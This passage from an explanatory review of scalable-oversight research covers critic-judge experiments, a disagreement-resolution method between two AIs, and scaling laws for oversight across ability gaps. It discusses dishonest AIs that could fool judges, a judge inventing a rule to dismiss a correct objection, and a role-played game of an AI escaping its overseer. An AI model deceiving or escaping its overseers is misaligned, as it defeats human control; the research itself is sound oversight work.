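In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence, without checking it against the program.

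Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On two of the programming pairings, the researchers also tried adding a second independent defender of an answer, but this did not close the gap with debate. One independent critique may therefore be able to replace a full debate, at least when the aim is a verdict on one answer. Rebuttals could still matter in training, where a reply can expose a critic that invents faults.

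The successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so they seem to have adopted its mistakes as well as its insights. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the pairings that gained were the most capable ones. A capable judge may be better at everything a debate requires.

The part of a critique that would help the railway engineer is a specific case they can test, such as "try two trains leaving the depot while signal 9 is faulty". If the critic only said that the scheme was unsafe, the engineer would have to decide whether to trust the critic too.

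### AIs that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a method borrowed from human mediation. Two AIs answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they proceed as follows:

1. Each AI reads the other's argument and names the *crux*, the disputed premise, step or smaller question behind the disagreement.
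2. It reconsiders how confident it is, in light of that point.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and answers.

Suppose one AI says the trains can never meet and the other says they can. They might find that they disagree only about whether a points motor can fail halfway through its movement. The engineer can look that up in the manufacturer's manual without reading either derivation.

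The researchers tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AIs disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, model judges | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers, model judges | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution, model judges | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
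| Copying the stronger AI | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average and in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, judges and advisers. But debate left these judges no more accurate than tossing a coin between the two AIs' answers, which would have scored 50%. Judges did better reading two separate arguments than watching a debate, and with the first pair of AIs, they also did better than with disagreement resolution.

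Copying the stronger AI did slightly better on average than disagreement resolution, but an overseer may not know which AI is stronger. The study therefore also included a balanced set of questions on which each AI was right about half the time, so copying either would score about 50%. On graduate-level science questions in that set, judges using disagreement resolution scored between 66% and 77%, which is good evidence that the exchange led them to the right answer more often than not. On the hardest questions they scored between 34% and 52%, no better than chance.

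The judge contributed very little to these results. The AIs reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in every collection, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy implies that over a third of the disputes ended with both AIs agreeing on the wrong answer. This is hardly oversight by the standard of soundness, because the judge almost always accepted those wrong answers. The method improved the answers the judge deferred to, but not the judge's ability to reject a bad one.

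This also explains why the advantage appeared mainly with weak judges. With the first pair of AIs, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed by about 3 points for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful evidence from a dispute. That fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that their weakest judges also gained nothing from debate.

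Disagreement resolution assumes that both AIs follow their instructions and look for the truth. Jiang and colleagues write that debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest AI. But in theory debate has an advantage, because it rewards an opponent for exposing a lie. An AI whose task is to reach agreement has no such reward, and a persistent liar could win by getting it to concede. The experiment didn't include AIs trained to deceive, so it doesn't show how well either method would handle them.

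The successful methods in these two studies allowed the AI to concede. Elasky and colleagues' critic could endorse the answer, and Jiang and colleagues' advisers could change their minds, whereas the debaters who did badly had to defend their first answer to the end. When an AI is free to concede, its refusal to do so is informative, so perhaps this freedom matters more than whether the exchange is friendly or hostile.

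### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes when an AI is much stronger than its overseer. Language models played both roles in four games. In one, a judge picked the winner of a debate. In the others, the overseer had to find a killer among the players, spot a flaw hidden in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

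They measured general ability with chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten times for every loss. They then used the game results to calculate how often oversight would succeed across such a gap. The calculation allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

| Game, with models in every role | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
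|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Spotting the flawed program | 10.0% |
| Preventing the escape | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate appears to do best, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. At an estimated 51.7%, debate therefore had almost no advantage left over guessing.

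One encouraging result from the debates was that more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges on a set of questions about common misconceptions. These debaters were following instructions and had not been trained to persuade, so debaters trained to win might behave differently.

### What is known about people

People do not seem to have judged both a debate and an exchange between AIs trying to agree in any experiment. The debate experiments with human judges compared debate with an adviser who had to defend an assigned answer, so they did not test cooperation. The experiment with two-sided explanations did not include a debate.

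The closest case is the experiment by Recchia and colleagues in which half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Those people did better when the AI was wrong, as the model judges did in the Google DeepMind experiments, but they did not show the model judges' matching loss when the AI was right.

However, their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, with an average squared error of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater trust in the AI, which was right three times out of four. If the AI had been less reliable, that extra trust could have made the other group's confidence the poorer guide.
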